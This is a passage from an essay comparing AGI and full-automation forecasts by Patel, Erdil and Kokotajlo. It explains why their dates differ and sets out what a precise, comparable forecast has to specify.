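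This unevenness affects the two kinds of date differently. A lawyer who gives an AI a complete file and wants one memo back may not need it to learn anything lasting, so AI could match lawyers at memos even if its memory stayed as poor as it is now. If AGI requires every ability, it can't arrive until somebody fixes the memory. Progress in mathematics brings AGI closer only if it helps fix the memory, which is roughly what Patel expects.

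### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

Patel forecasts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

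The ten years between these dates don't measure how much Patel and Erdil disagree, because the dates are for different milestones. AI could match the best experts in every field, which is a very high standard, without doing all the work. Full automation also requires machines to take over that work, normally including physical jobs, and whether they do depends on cost. Someone could consistently expect superhuman AI experts in 2030 and full automation in 2040 if they thought factories would need ten years to build the robots.

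The discussion also produced forecasts for a shared milestone, which make a fairer comparison:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | At least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same as Kokotajlo's | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

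Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree about the facts, but with probabilities of 20% and somewhat more than 50%, both accept that the outcome is quite possible. They told Patel that they didn't consider the difference huge. A reader who compared only Kokotajlo's expectation of superintelligence in 2027 with Erdil's 2040 could easily miss this.

Erdil traces the disagreement to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep improving very quickly on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data because each generation would find better ways to use them. For this to happen, the improvements would have to continue through many powers of ten before running out, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely within three years.

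Patel's case for rapid progress starts from mathematics, but he argues that AI research suits current models even better. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient, which they can test by experiment without a deep theory of why it works. In mathematics, by contrast, working through a long list of conjectures is worth much less than a new concept such as group theory. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

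These are good reasons to expect AI research to speed up, but they don't directly support "every field", because most fields lack such quick checks on whether an idea is right. Kokotajlo answers that automated research would also remove most current limitations, such as the need for huge amounts of data.

If Kokotajlo is right, automating AI research would bring all 20 task families to parity within a short time. Their dates would be highly correlated, and the date for the last family would be close to the average. If the feedback loop stalls, progress in each family would depend on its own data, tools or robots, and the last could be many years behind. So Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree about when AI will match ordinary accountants and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

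Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to do simple jobs like folding laundry at about human speed. These tasks require learning unfamiliar rules and doing physical work, two areas where AI has lagged. Success would narrow the gap between the fastest and slowest families, but it wouldn't settle whether software alone can drive an explosion.

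### What a forecast has to state

Two dates are comparable only if they cover the same work. "Legal work" isn't specific enough, because AI may match experts at drafting memos years before or after it matches them at advising clients. The dates must also use the same human standard and the same rule for whether AI has to meet it on average, on a fixed share of tasks or on all of them.

A forecast should also state whether the work includes physical tasks, the maximum cost of the AI, and whether the AI must already be doing the work or only be capable of it. A company could have a capable model for months before anyone outside can test it.

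A forecast's probability matters as much as its year. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so two people could quote the same survey and give dates 20 years apart. Any conditions should be quoted too. The 2047 date, for example, is conditional on science continuing undisturbed.

A forecast that met all these requirements might read: "There is a 50% chance that by the end of 2028, a publicly available AI will do at least 90% of the computer-based tasks in small-company tax accounting as well as the median accountant with five years' experience, given the same files and software, at no more than the accountant's cost, whether or not firms use it." The wording is clumsy, but two forecasters who disagreed about it would be disputing the same claim.
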